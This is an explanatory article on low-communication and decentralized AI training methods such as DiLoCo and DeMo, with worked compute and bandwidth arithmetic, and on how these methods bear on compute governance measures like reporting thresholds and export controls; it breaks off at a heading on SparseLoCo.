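# Decentralized and Low-Communication AI Training and the Governance of Compute

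## What does compute governance assume about how AI is trained?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government might require cloud companies to report very large jobs, restrict exports of the most powerful chips, or attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. These measures work best when a large training run (the long computation that produces a model) needs one big, conspicuous building full of chips, as the largest runs did until recently.

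Researchers have since published methods, known as low-communication training, that let distant machines train one model while exchanging far less data than before. Large companies can use these methods to train a model across several of their own data centers. Startups have used them to train models over the ordinary internet on machines that belong to many different contributors. How much this complicates compute governance depends on what a chip does during training and what data it has to exchange with other chips.

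### One training step and its cost

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training starts with random parameters and repeats a cycle called the training step, often hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and measure how far its predictions are from the actual next tokens. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the error. The update then shifts every parameter slightly in that direction.

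The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much because, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains, it has to produce gradients for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights. Two plus four gives six, and so

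C = 6 × N × T

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in training. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with size, still uses the factor of 6. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, usually written 6e24.

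The formula is approximate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10 percent of the compute in the models studied. The paper also counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a fraction of their parameters, so a trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of them at a time takes about as much compute to train, per token, as the hypothetical model above. The formula applies to pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model generates answers and a scoring system grades them, uses many more forward passes for each backward pass, so the factor of 6 does not apply.

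### Why the chips sit in one building

One H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, would need about 640 years to train the invented model. This figure uses an assumption from a cost estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that the chip sustains 30 percent of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s would finish in a little over three weeks if they lost no time coordinating.

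They do lose time, and how much depends on the bandwidth and latency of the links between them. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before data sent from one end begins to arrive at the other. *Decentralized Training Looms*, from Pluralis, a startup that builds internet training systems and so has a stake in the subject, gives typical speeds of about 200 megabits per second (Mbps) over the internet and 500 gigabits per second inside a data center, which is 2,500 times as fast. Sending one 32-bit number for each parameter of the invented model would take roughly six seconds on the faster link and almost four and a half hours on the slower one.

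Latency, however, cannot be eliminated by spending more money. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the researcher Ege Erdil points out that every connection along a route adds a fixed delay and that light in optical fiber travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal therefore needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers, whatever the cable's capacity. This delay can matter a good deal to a company with its own fiber between sites, but it hardly matters to someone on a home connection who waits hours for the data to transfer.

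The data that chips must exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, each node (one self-contained unit of hardware, from a home computer to a server cluster) holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and trains it on a different share of the text. The forward pass needs no communication between replicas, but at the end of every step they must all combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical, as described in JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an engineering manual. Each replica has to send as many numbers as the model has parameters, regardless of how many tokens it has just processed.

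*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses a hypothetical batch that takes 4 seconds to compute to show how slow synchronization reduces chip utilization. If synchronization takes 1 second inside a data center, the chips compute 80 percent of the time. If it takes 60 seconds over the internet, they compute for 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25 percent of the time.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the text. One node holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each node sends its activations, the intermediate results for every token, to the node with the next layers, and gradients return along the same route during the backward pass. This suits models too large for any one node's memory. The traffic is light for a data center network but heavy for a home connection. If the invented model represents each token by 8,000 numbers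 of 32 bits between layers, a 60 Mbps link carries about 230 tokens a second, and moving 10 trillion tokens across a single boundary, in one direction only, would take about 1,350 years.

A replica in data parallelism has the whole model, so it could in principle train alone for a while and synchronize later, whereas a node in a pipeline can't compute anything until activations reach it.

The research organization Epoch AI has worked out what data parallelism over home internet would mean at the scale of a leading model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the dimensions of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and an upload speed of 60 Mbps, which it gives as typical for consumers. Every node sends its gradient and receives the combined result after each step, in 32-bit numbers:

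- 14.8 trillion training tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000 updates
- 2 transfers × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits per update
- 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days per update
- 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years

This counts only the time spent communicating, not computing. Adding computers would not help, because each one would still have to send the full gradient. A faster home connection shortens the run only in proportion to its speed, so at Pluralis's 200 Mbps the run would still take about 1,500 years. Using the same arithmetic, Epoch AI estimates that the largest model such a link could synchronize in ten minutes has roughly 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek v3.

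The calculation is deliberately naive, and researchers have since challenged two of its assumptions, both of which raise the amount of communication required. It assumes that the replicas synchronize after every step, whereas a method such as DiLoCo lets them train independently for hundreds of steps, and that they send every number at full precision. The conclusion still holds for ordinary training, where the solution is to put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

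The resulting buildings are easy to notice, partly because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A year later, Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about the consumption of 80,000 households, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

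### Four properties and the measures that rest on them

Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes compare compute with the other inputs to AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm as an example of how badly controls on ideas can go. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that can serve only a limited number of users at once. They conclude that compute can be used to govern AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

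*Detectable* means that outsiders can notice the hardware. A large AI cluster occupies a building up to the size of several football fields, needs permits and a major power connection, and can cost billions of dollars. Governments can therefore estimate a rival's capacity from satellite images and public records, or check companies' reports about their clusters against what is visible. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. They also concede that most large data centers are not used for AI training, so finding one reveals little about the work inside it.

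*Excludable* means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Export controls depend on this, as do "know your customer" rules, under which cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing power and can cut off customers who break the law. A more speculative proposal would build this control into the chip, which would slow down or stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed its digital license.

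*Quantifiable* means that a regulator can measure compute. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed to get a cluster's capacity in operations per second, and the formula above gives the total number of operations used to train a model. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to runs or clusters above a certain size, need one of these two numbers. Cloud companies already hold much of the evidence, since they bill by the chip-hour. The total number of training operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a poor one for specialized systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance at its task with less than 1e23 FLOP.

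*Concentrated* means that a few companies dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for the design of data-center graphics chips. A few governments can therefore restrict supply to a whole country. The same concentration would make it conceivable to create an international chip registry in which producers and resellers record every transfer of a chip from the factory onward.

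Spreading a training run over distant sites mainly threatens detectability, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that decentralized training might undermine it. The chips still come from the same few factories, and inspectors can still count any they find. Sastry and colleagues also write that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. Better algorithms reduce the amount of compute needed, better chips lower its price, and communication-efficient training reduces the need for a large data center.

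One of their proposed measures depends on that need even more directly. Regulators could have manufacturers limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster without permission. The limit works only as long as large-scale training needs fast links. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, relied on a similar assumption, because its reporting requirement for clusters covered only machines in a single data center with connections above 100 gigabits per second.

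Opinions differ on how long the assumption will hold. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the leading models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the reliance on centralized, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile" and suggests that detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. People who build distributed systems see this weakness as an opportunity. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists detectability and the other properties, and presents its own protocol as a direct attack on the bottleneck. Kryś and colleagues, however, expect compute to remain important because low-communication methods change how a developer can arrange chips, but not how many a leading model requires. The two positions are compatible, since a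 run can need as many chips as ever and still become harder to find.

### Three cases

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from terminology. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed" training for a run across several distant pools of compute with one central entity in charge, and "decentralised" training for a run on compute contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. They sort examples by the number of parties and the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one location, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and many locations, and INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, had many parties and many locations. They know of no example of many parties pooling their chips in one place.

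Other sources use "decentralized" more loosely. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, for instance, applies it to a single company's data centers at 23 power plants. It is clearer to call that multi-site training and to keep "decentralized" for machines that belong to many independent contributors. Ownership is also a firmer test than coordination because, as Kryś and colleagues note, no training protocol is fully decentralized yet. A startup that assigns work to other people's machines is still a coordinator that a regulator can contact.

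Multi-site training by one company is the easiest case for governments to oversee, because the owner is known and the sites are large. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a leading model, even across several locations, and that the fiber between sites would be easy to track.

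Organizers of decentralized training generally publicize their runs, so a regulator may have no trouble learning of one. Stopping it would be harder, particularly if a network ever operated without a coordinator and let contributors join and leave at will. The rules may also deliberately exempt some of the hardware, since Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating consumer-grade chips, to protect privacy and ordinary economic activity.

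In the remaining case, a developer tries to hide a run from a regulator. One way is compute structuring, in which the developer divides the run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. The term comes from finance, where criminals split large sums into small transactions to stay under the reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make compute structuring significantly more feasible than before, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. The hardware might be exactly what a law-abiding company would use for multi-site training, but the regulator would have to discover the run without the developer's help.

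## How can distant sites train one model while rarely communicating?

When replicas train alone, the hard part is merging the diverged copies afterwards without losing what each one learned.

Researchers worked on this problem before anyone trained large language models. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces its method to federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to train a shared model on mobile devices that keep their data private. Each device trains the current model for a while on its own data and sends back only the new parameters. A server averages these to get the next version of the model, and the cycle repeats.

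Local SGD applies the same idea to machines in general. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plainest form of the training step, run on small random batches of data. In local SGD, several machines train this way separately and average their parameters once in a while. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, worked out how long they can wait. For smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions with a single lowest point, M machines still learn about M times as fast as one, provided that the number of steps between averagings is at most on the order of

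H = √(S / (M × b))

where S is the number of steps each machine takes and b the number of examples in its batch. A run four times as long can wait twice as long between averagings, while a run with four times as many machines can wait only half as long.

Stich gave no guarantee for neural networks, whose loss functions have many valleys and ridges. Douillard and colleagues note that most earlier work synchronized at least every 20 steps, and they cite a 2021 study of image classifiers in which local SGD did worse with 16 or more replicas.

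### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a Google DeepMind method that lets replicas train alone for hundreds of steps. It uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change of the parameters. The inner optimizer runs inside each replica at every step, and the outer optimizer runs only when the replicas synchronize. A replica can be a whole cluster whose chips use ordinary data parallelism among themselves. With M replicas and H inner steps, one round goes as follows:

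1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H steps with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and sends nothing to the others. Replica i ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change over those H steps: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M
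5. The outer optimizer updates a running sum of past changes, v, and then the shared parameters: v ← 0.9v + Δ, followed by θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9v)
6. Every replica replaces its parameters with the new θ, and the next round begins.

Step 5 uses a standard rule, Nesterov momentum, and the settings 0.7 and 0.9 worked best in the 2023 experiments. Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Federated averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. In DiLoCo's first round, the momentum v rises from 0 to 0.08, so the parameter moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106, and lands at 0.894, slightly beyond both replicas. Over later rounds, v makes the steps larger in directions the replicas keep moving and smaller in directions that keep reversing. When Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging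 as the outer step, it performed poorly.

Each synchronization moves as much data as an ordinary exchange of gradients, but it happens only once every H steps. Epoch AI calculated that training a model of DeepSeek v3's size over home internet would take 5,000 years. With H = 500, that would fall to roughly ten. Compressing the updates can cut the traffic further. The replicas could also share the running statistics that AdamW keeps for every parameter, but Douillard and colleagues found that this tripled the traffic without a significant improvement.

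### Why replicas drift and why averaging still works

Replicas drift apart because they train on different data. Each batch moves a replica's parameters in a slightly different direction, and the next gradient is computed from those changed parameters. Stich proves that the average squared distance between the replicas and their mean is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the learning rate (the length of a step), G bounds the size of the gradients, and H is the maximum number of steps between synchronizations. The distance therefore grows at most in proportion to H, and a lower learning rate reduces it. Drift of this size does little harm on a bowl-shaped function, because the function's value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points.

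The case for averaging neural networks is empirical. Douillard and colleagues rely on linear mode connectivity, the finding that loss often stays low along the straight line between two related networks, so a blend of the two works as well as either. DiLoCo returns all replicas to a common starting point every round, which keeps them closely related. The team also measured how closely the pseudo-gradients of eight replicas aligned. Agreement rose as the number of inner steps increased from 250 to 1,000, although one might expect the opposite. They suggest that the random part of each replica's movement cancels out over many steps, leaving the shared part.

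The pseudo-gradients were less similar when each replica trained on a different kind of text, and their average then shrank with the square root of the number of replicas. Vectors at right angles behave this way, so the average of eight such vectors of equal length is only about 35 percent as long as each of them. The replicas were mostly moving in different directions, and averaging diluted each one's progress. The final model was still about as good as with randomly divided text, which suggests that much of what averaging dilutes is not needed.

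Theory provides little support for intervals this long. Ignoring the constants that Stich's formula leaves out, a run of 64,000 steps on eight machines with batches of 512 examples could take about four steps between averagings, while DiLoCo's main experiment used 500.

### The 2023 experiment and its replication

In that experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They first trained one copy conventionally for 24,000 steps, then trained eight replicas of it for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500. To make the test harder, they gave each replica a different type of text. They scored the models by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

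| Training method | Compute | Time | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, synchronized every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, synchronized every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed the synchronous run that used the same compute and time. But that run was a fairly weak baseline because it used very large batches, which make inefficient use of compute. A single replica that used the same compute over more steps did better than both, but took eight times as long.

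The team then varied one setting at a time. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent, and losing half of all synchronizations at random raised it by at most 2.1 percent. Extra replicas helped less and less, and going from 8 to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard and colleagues list these diminishing returns among the method's limitations, along with the size of their models, which had 60 to 400 million parameters when the leading models had about a thousand times as many.

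Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, repeated the experiment with public code. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch with eight replicas and 500 inner steps. The model reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for the synchronous run with the same compute. It was clearly worse at the halfway point and caught up only at the very end of the 88,000 steps.

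Jaghouar and colleagues then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four replicas, each with eight H100s. The synchronous run reached 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when it synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when it synchronized every 500. They attribute the wider gap to batches four times as large as in the smaller experiment, which meant that 500 steps covered four times as much text. Inner steps are therefore a poor unit for comparing experiments, since the amount of training between synchronizations also depends on batch size.

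The team also ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model on rented machines in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 Mbps. The replicas synchronized every 500 steps, the interval that had produced the weaker model. They trained alone for about 67 minutes and then spent about five minutes synchronizing, or 6.9 percent of the time. Synchronizing every 125 steps over the same links would have taken about 23 percent of the time. With a slow connection, the operator therefore has to choose between more idle time for the chips and a worse model.

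### What extra replicas cost

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's performance changes with the size of the model. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps, far more often than in 2023. Every model was to get 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be efficient. One formula summarizes the loss L for N parameters and M replicas:

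L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Larger models have lower loss, and more replicas raise it slightly. Epoch AI reads these results as a penalty equivalent to using 1.5 times less compute when a developer goes from one replica to eight. Charles and colleagues do not state such a figure, but their formula allows a check:

- Eight replicas multiply the loss by 8^0.0116, which is 1.024, an increase of 2.4 percent.
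- To make up for 2.4 percent, the model has to be 28 percent larger, since 1.28^0.0985 is also 1.024.
- A model 28 percent larger also gets 28 percent more tokens, so its compute rises by 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.6 times.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 is therefore close to the fitted formula. However, the formula assigns the same penalty to models of every size, while the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. By the same arithmetic, the penalty for eight replicas is a factor of about 1.9 at 90 million parameters and 1.3 at 2.4 billion, the largest size at which the team tried eight. These factors are relative to DiLoCo with one replica, which is slightly better than ordinary training at every size because the outer step helps even when there are no other replicas to synchronize with. Relative to ordinary data parallelism, the factor at 2.4 billion is about 1.25.

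Charles and colleagues found that the penalty persisted in larger models when they trained with four replicas. They trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from smaller runs. Two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism at both sizes, with a loss of 2.086 against 2.090 at 10 billion. Four replicas were about 0.3 percent worse at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion. The gap stopped shrinking even though their separate formulas for four replicas and for data parallelism imply that it should have closed at around 4 billion. The predicted settings may be part of the reason, since nobody tuned the larger runs. A gap of 0.3 percent corresponds to only about 6 percent more compute.

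The same researchers simulated how fast a link between sites DiLoCo would need to train DeepSeek v3. To keep the chips computing half of the time, data parallelism would need about 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo would need 4.3 with 100 inner steps and 1.7 with 300. A company with its own fiber can easily supply 1.7 gigabits per second, but that is almost 30 times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload speed.

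### Synchronizing without stopping

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but leaves it in bursts. Every H steps each replica has to send a full set of parameters, and the chips sit idle until the exchange is complete. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to the method:

- The replicas synchronize the model in fragments of three layers, on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, one fragment synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on.
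- The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged update arrives a few steps later, each replica applies it to the older shared version of the fragment and blends the result with the parameters it has trained in the meantime.
- The replicas send their pseudo-gradients at 4 bits per number instead of 32.

Overlapping communication with training also takes care of latency, which hardly matters when an exchange may last as long as a full training step.

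Splitting the model also saves memory. Ordinary DiLoCo stores the old shared parameters and the momentum v alongside the model, which takes about two thirds more memory than data parallelism. The streaming version keeps only the current fragment of each on the chip, which adds about 2 percent for a model with 100 billion parameters, and can store the rest in cheaper memory.

The main test used a model with 1 billion parameters and two replicas that synchronized each fragment every 100 steps. After 250 billion tokens, the loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism, and the replicas had sent about 11 terabytes instead of 4,400. Accuracy was slightly higher on two of three question-answering tests and about two points lower on the third, ARC-Easy. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Because there were only two replicas, these results provide little evidence about the drift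 that caused problems with more replicas.

A result from June 2026 shows that the changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the time replicas spend waiting, tests the overlap from Streaming DiLoCo for comparison, without splitting the model, in a run with 1.5 billion parameters. With five steps of overlap, training diverged after about 900 steps in one configuration and 500 in another, meaning that the loss shot up and never recovered. The likely reason is that a replica can absorb slightly outdated values for three layers while the rest of the model stays put, but not for all layers at once. Earlier tests had found almost no harm from ten steps of overlap, but they used a model a third of the size and synchronized it in fragments. The June experiments also showed that five steps of overlap hardly improve chip use on slow connections, where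 one exchange lasts much longer than five steps.

### Training through failures

In both versions of DiLoCo described so far, replicas train in lockstep, so a failure at one site stalls the others. In April 2026, a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which presents a version without this dependence.

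The method connects the replicas through a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary servers without AI chips and keeps the official copy of the parameters. The model is divided into 24 fragments. At each step the syncer collects one fragment from the replicas, performs the outer update and sends the result back about two steps later, while the replicas keep training. Each fragment synchronizes once every 24 steps.

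The syncer can proceed once a single replica has reported, but it first waits up to about one training step for others. It weights each replica's contribution by the number of tokens processed since the last synchronization, multiplied by the number of tokens per step. A replica that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from another replica and rejoins.

To test the method on mixed hardware, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four replicas on one generation of TPU, Google's AI chip, and four on another. The slowest replicas ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, the hardware did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, utilization rose to 100 percent, but average scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. The short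 extra wait, which lets the syncer merge several replicas at once, kept utilization at 100 percent and brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0.

The team simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average, so that a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. In the simulation, data parallelism that can shrink and regrow around failed chips did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas. The researchers then replayed the same failure pattern while training a real model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Average text scores were 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for data parallelism. The real runs used on the order of a thousand chips, so the reliability gains at a million chips are simulated rather than measured.

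The Decoupled DiLoCo team also changed the averaging step in a way that bears on drift, by averaging the length and direction of the pseudo-gradients separately. A plain average shrinks when replicas pull in different directions, as it did in the 2023 measurements, and averaging length separately presumably prevents that. The team report that this made the outer optimizer less sensitive to its settings and improved results as they added replicas.

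Another experiment started with four replicas and temporarily added up to twelve more, as a company might when it has idle chips at night. For the same total compute, sixteen replicas cut the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model to 62 percent of the original without reducing quality. Data parallelism with the same extra chips cut it to 80 percent.

Because one syncer coordinates everything, the design suits a company with several sites better than a network of strangers. If a government shut down one of eight equal sites, the run would slow by about an eighth but continue.

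### The scales tested so far

| Method | Source | Largest model (parameters) | Replicas at that size | Inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 400 million | 8 | 500 |
| OpenDiLoCo | Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 and 500 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 4 billion | 2 | 100 |
| DiLoCo scaling laws | Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 |
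| Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo team | 9 billion | 8 | 24 |

The most quoted result, 500 times less communication with no loss of quality, comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters. As the models grew, the teams synchronized more often and seldom used more than eight replicas. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronizations and found that the loss rose with the interval, but less so in larger models. That is encouraging for long intervals at large scale, but none of the five studies combines a model of 10 billion parameters with both a long interval and many replicas. The only test with 64 replicas used a model of 150 million parameters.

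Decoupled DiLoCo's training of a 5-billion-parameter model used the most compute of any run in the table's studies. By the formula for training compute, it took about 3e22 FLOP, 1/200 of the 6e24 needed for the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model. A company linking eight of its own data centers would stay within the number of replicas that researchers have tried, so its main risk would be that the results don't hold for much larger models. A volunteer network with hundreds of replicas would also risk the results not holding for that many replicas, and the evidence on this from small models is discouraging.

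## How far can the exchanged updates be compressed?

Synchronizing less often reduces the number of exchanges but not the size of each one. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each, one full update is 320 gigabits, and sending it one way over a 100 Mbps link takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes. Researchers have therefore also tried to shrink the updates. *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on sparse communication, groups their methods into quantization, sparsification and low-rank approximation.

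### What each method discards

Quantization means writing each number with fewer bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, while two bits can distinguish only four. SparseLoCo, a method from the startup Covenant AI, uses two. The sender splits the range of values into four equal bins, replaces each value with the average of its bin, and sends the four averages once, followed by a 2-bit code per value. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) report in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that a model with 512 million parameters reached the same loss, 2.70, with 2-bit as with 32-bit values. With 1-bit values the loss was 4.79, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 120 instead of 15. Other teams have tried 1-bit updates, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown them to work at scale.

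Sparsification means sending only some entries of the update and treating the rest as zero. The choice of entries matters a great deal. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 percent of the entries, choosing the largest gave a loss of 2.70 and choosing at random gave 2.98. The receiver also has to know where each entry belongs. SparseLoCo cuts the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, so each position takes 12 bits, while the value itself takes 2.

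In low-rank approximation, the sender replaces a layer's gradient, which is a matrix, with two much thinner matrices whose product is close to it. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, while two factors of rank 32 (8,192 × 32 numbers each) have about 524,000 together, or 128 times fewer. The best-known method is PowerSGD. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) tested it on a 300-million-parameter model and found that ranks below 16 did substantial damage. Rank 32 reduced traffic about 26 times, but training needed 1,000 uncompressed steps first, since it often became unstable with 500.

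### Sending the remainder later

Suppose a replica can send only one of the three entries in its update, and training changes the three parameters by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 in every round. The replica would send the first entry, the largest, each time, and the other two parameters would never move. Error feedback prevents this by having the replica keep whatever it did not send in a buffer and add it to the next update before choosing again.

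| Round | Buffer plus new update | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.06, −0.04 | 0.10 (first entry) | 0, 0.06, −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.12, −0.08 | 0.12 (second entry) | 0.10, 0, −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.06, −0.12 | 0.20 (first entry) | 0, 0.06, −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.12, −0.16 | −0.16 (third entry) | 0.10, 0.12, 0 |

For each parameter, the amounts sent and stored add up to exactly four rounds of change. Small entries are sent in later rounds. The buffer that stores unsent amounts can also hold the rounding errors from quantization. In practice, SparseLoCo multiplies this buffer by 0.95 each round, so older amounts gradually shrink.

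### DeMo

DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum, comes from Nous Research, a startup whose work on training over the internet goes by the name DisTrO. Unlike DiLoCo, it synchronizes at every step and relies on compression alone. Each replica keeps a momentum buffer, a running sum of its recent gradients. One step goes as follows:

1. Each replica adds its own gradient to its own momentum buffer, without averaging gradients with the others.
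2. It cuts the buffer into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, an operation familiar from JPEG images. This turns the block's 4,096 numbers into the strengths of 4,096 fixed wave patterns.
3. It sends the k strongest patterns in each block and subtracts all or part of them from the buffer, which thereby doubles as the error-feedback buffer and takes no extra memory.
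4. Every replica adds up the patterns from all replicas, reverses the transform, and moves each parameter by a fixed amount up or down, depending on the sign of the result.

Each wave pattern covers its whole block, so a few patterns can change all 4,096 parameters, whereas a few raw entries would change only a few. In tests by Peng and colleagues, random patterns did marginally better than waves, which suggests that spreading the update across the block matters more than using waves to do it. They chose the cosine transform because it takes less computation.

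The experiments used models with 300 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. With 8 patterns per block of 4,096 parameters, each replica of the smaller model uploaded 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, or 85 times less. The reduction is less than 4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 times because, going by the reported volumes, each pattern took about 12 bytes, while the ordinary run sent 2 bytes per parameter. The larger model, with 16 patterns per block, uploaded 44 times less. Both models scored at least as well on three benchmarks as models trained ordinarily with AdamW.

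That comparison favors DeMo, because the AdamW runs used recommended learning rates. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW extensively in a shorter experiment with the 300-million-parameter model, DeMo did worse after the same number of updates. Sarfi and colleagues, whose own method competes with DeMo, measured a loss of 2.83 for DeMo and 2.69 for AdamW.

Downloads shrink much less than uploads. In an ordinary exchange, machines can average updates along the way, so each replica receives one averaged update however many replicas take part. Sparse updates from different replicas contain different entries, and in DeMo each replica receives every update. With eight replicas and 32 patterns per block, Peng and colleagues calculate that uploads shrink 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold. With 64 replicas, downloads would shrink only twofold. They acknowledge that all methods that send only the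 largest entries share this limitation, and they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers. *DeToNATION* (2025), which adapts the method, notes that the original DeMo does not let several chips share the storage of one replica, which large models require.

### SparseLoCo

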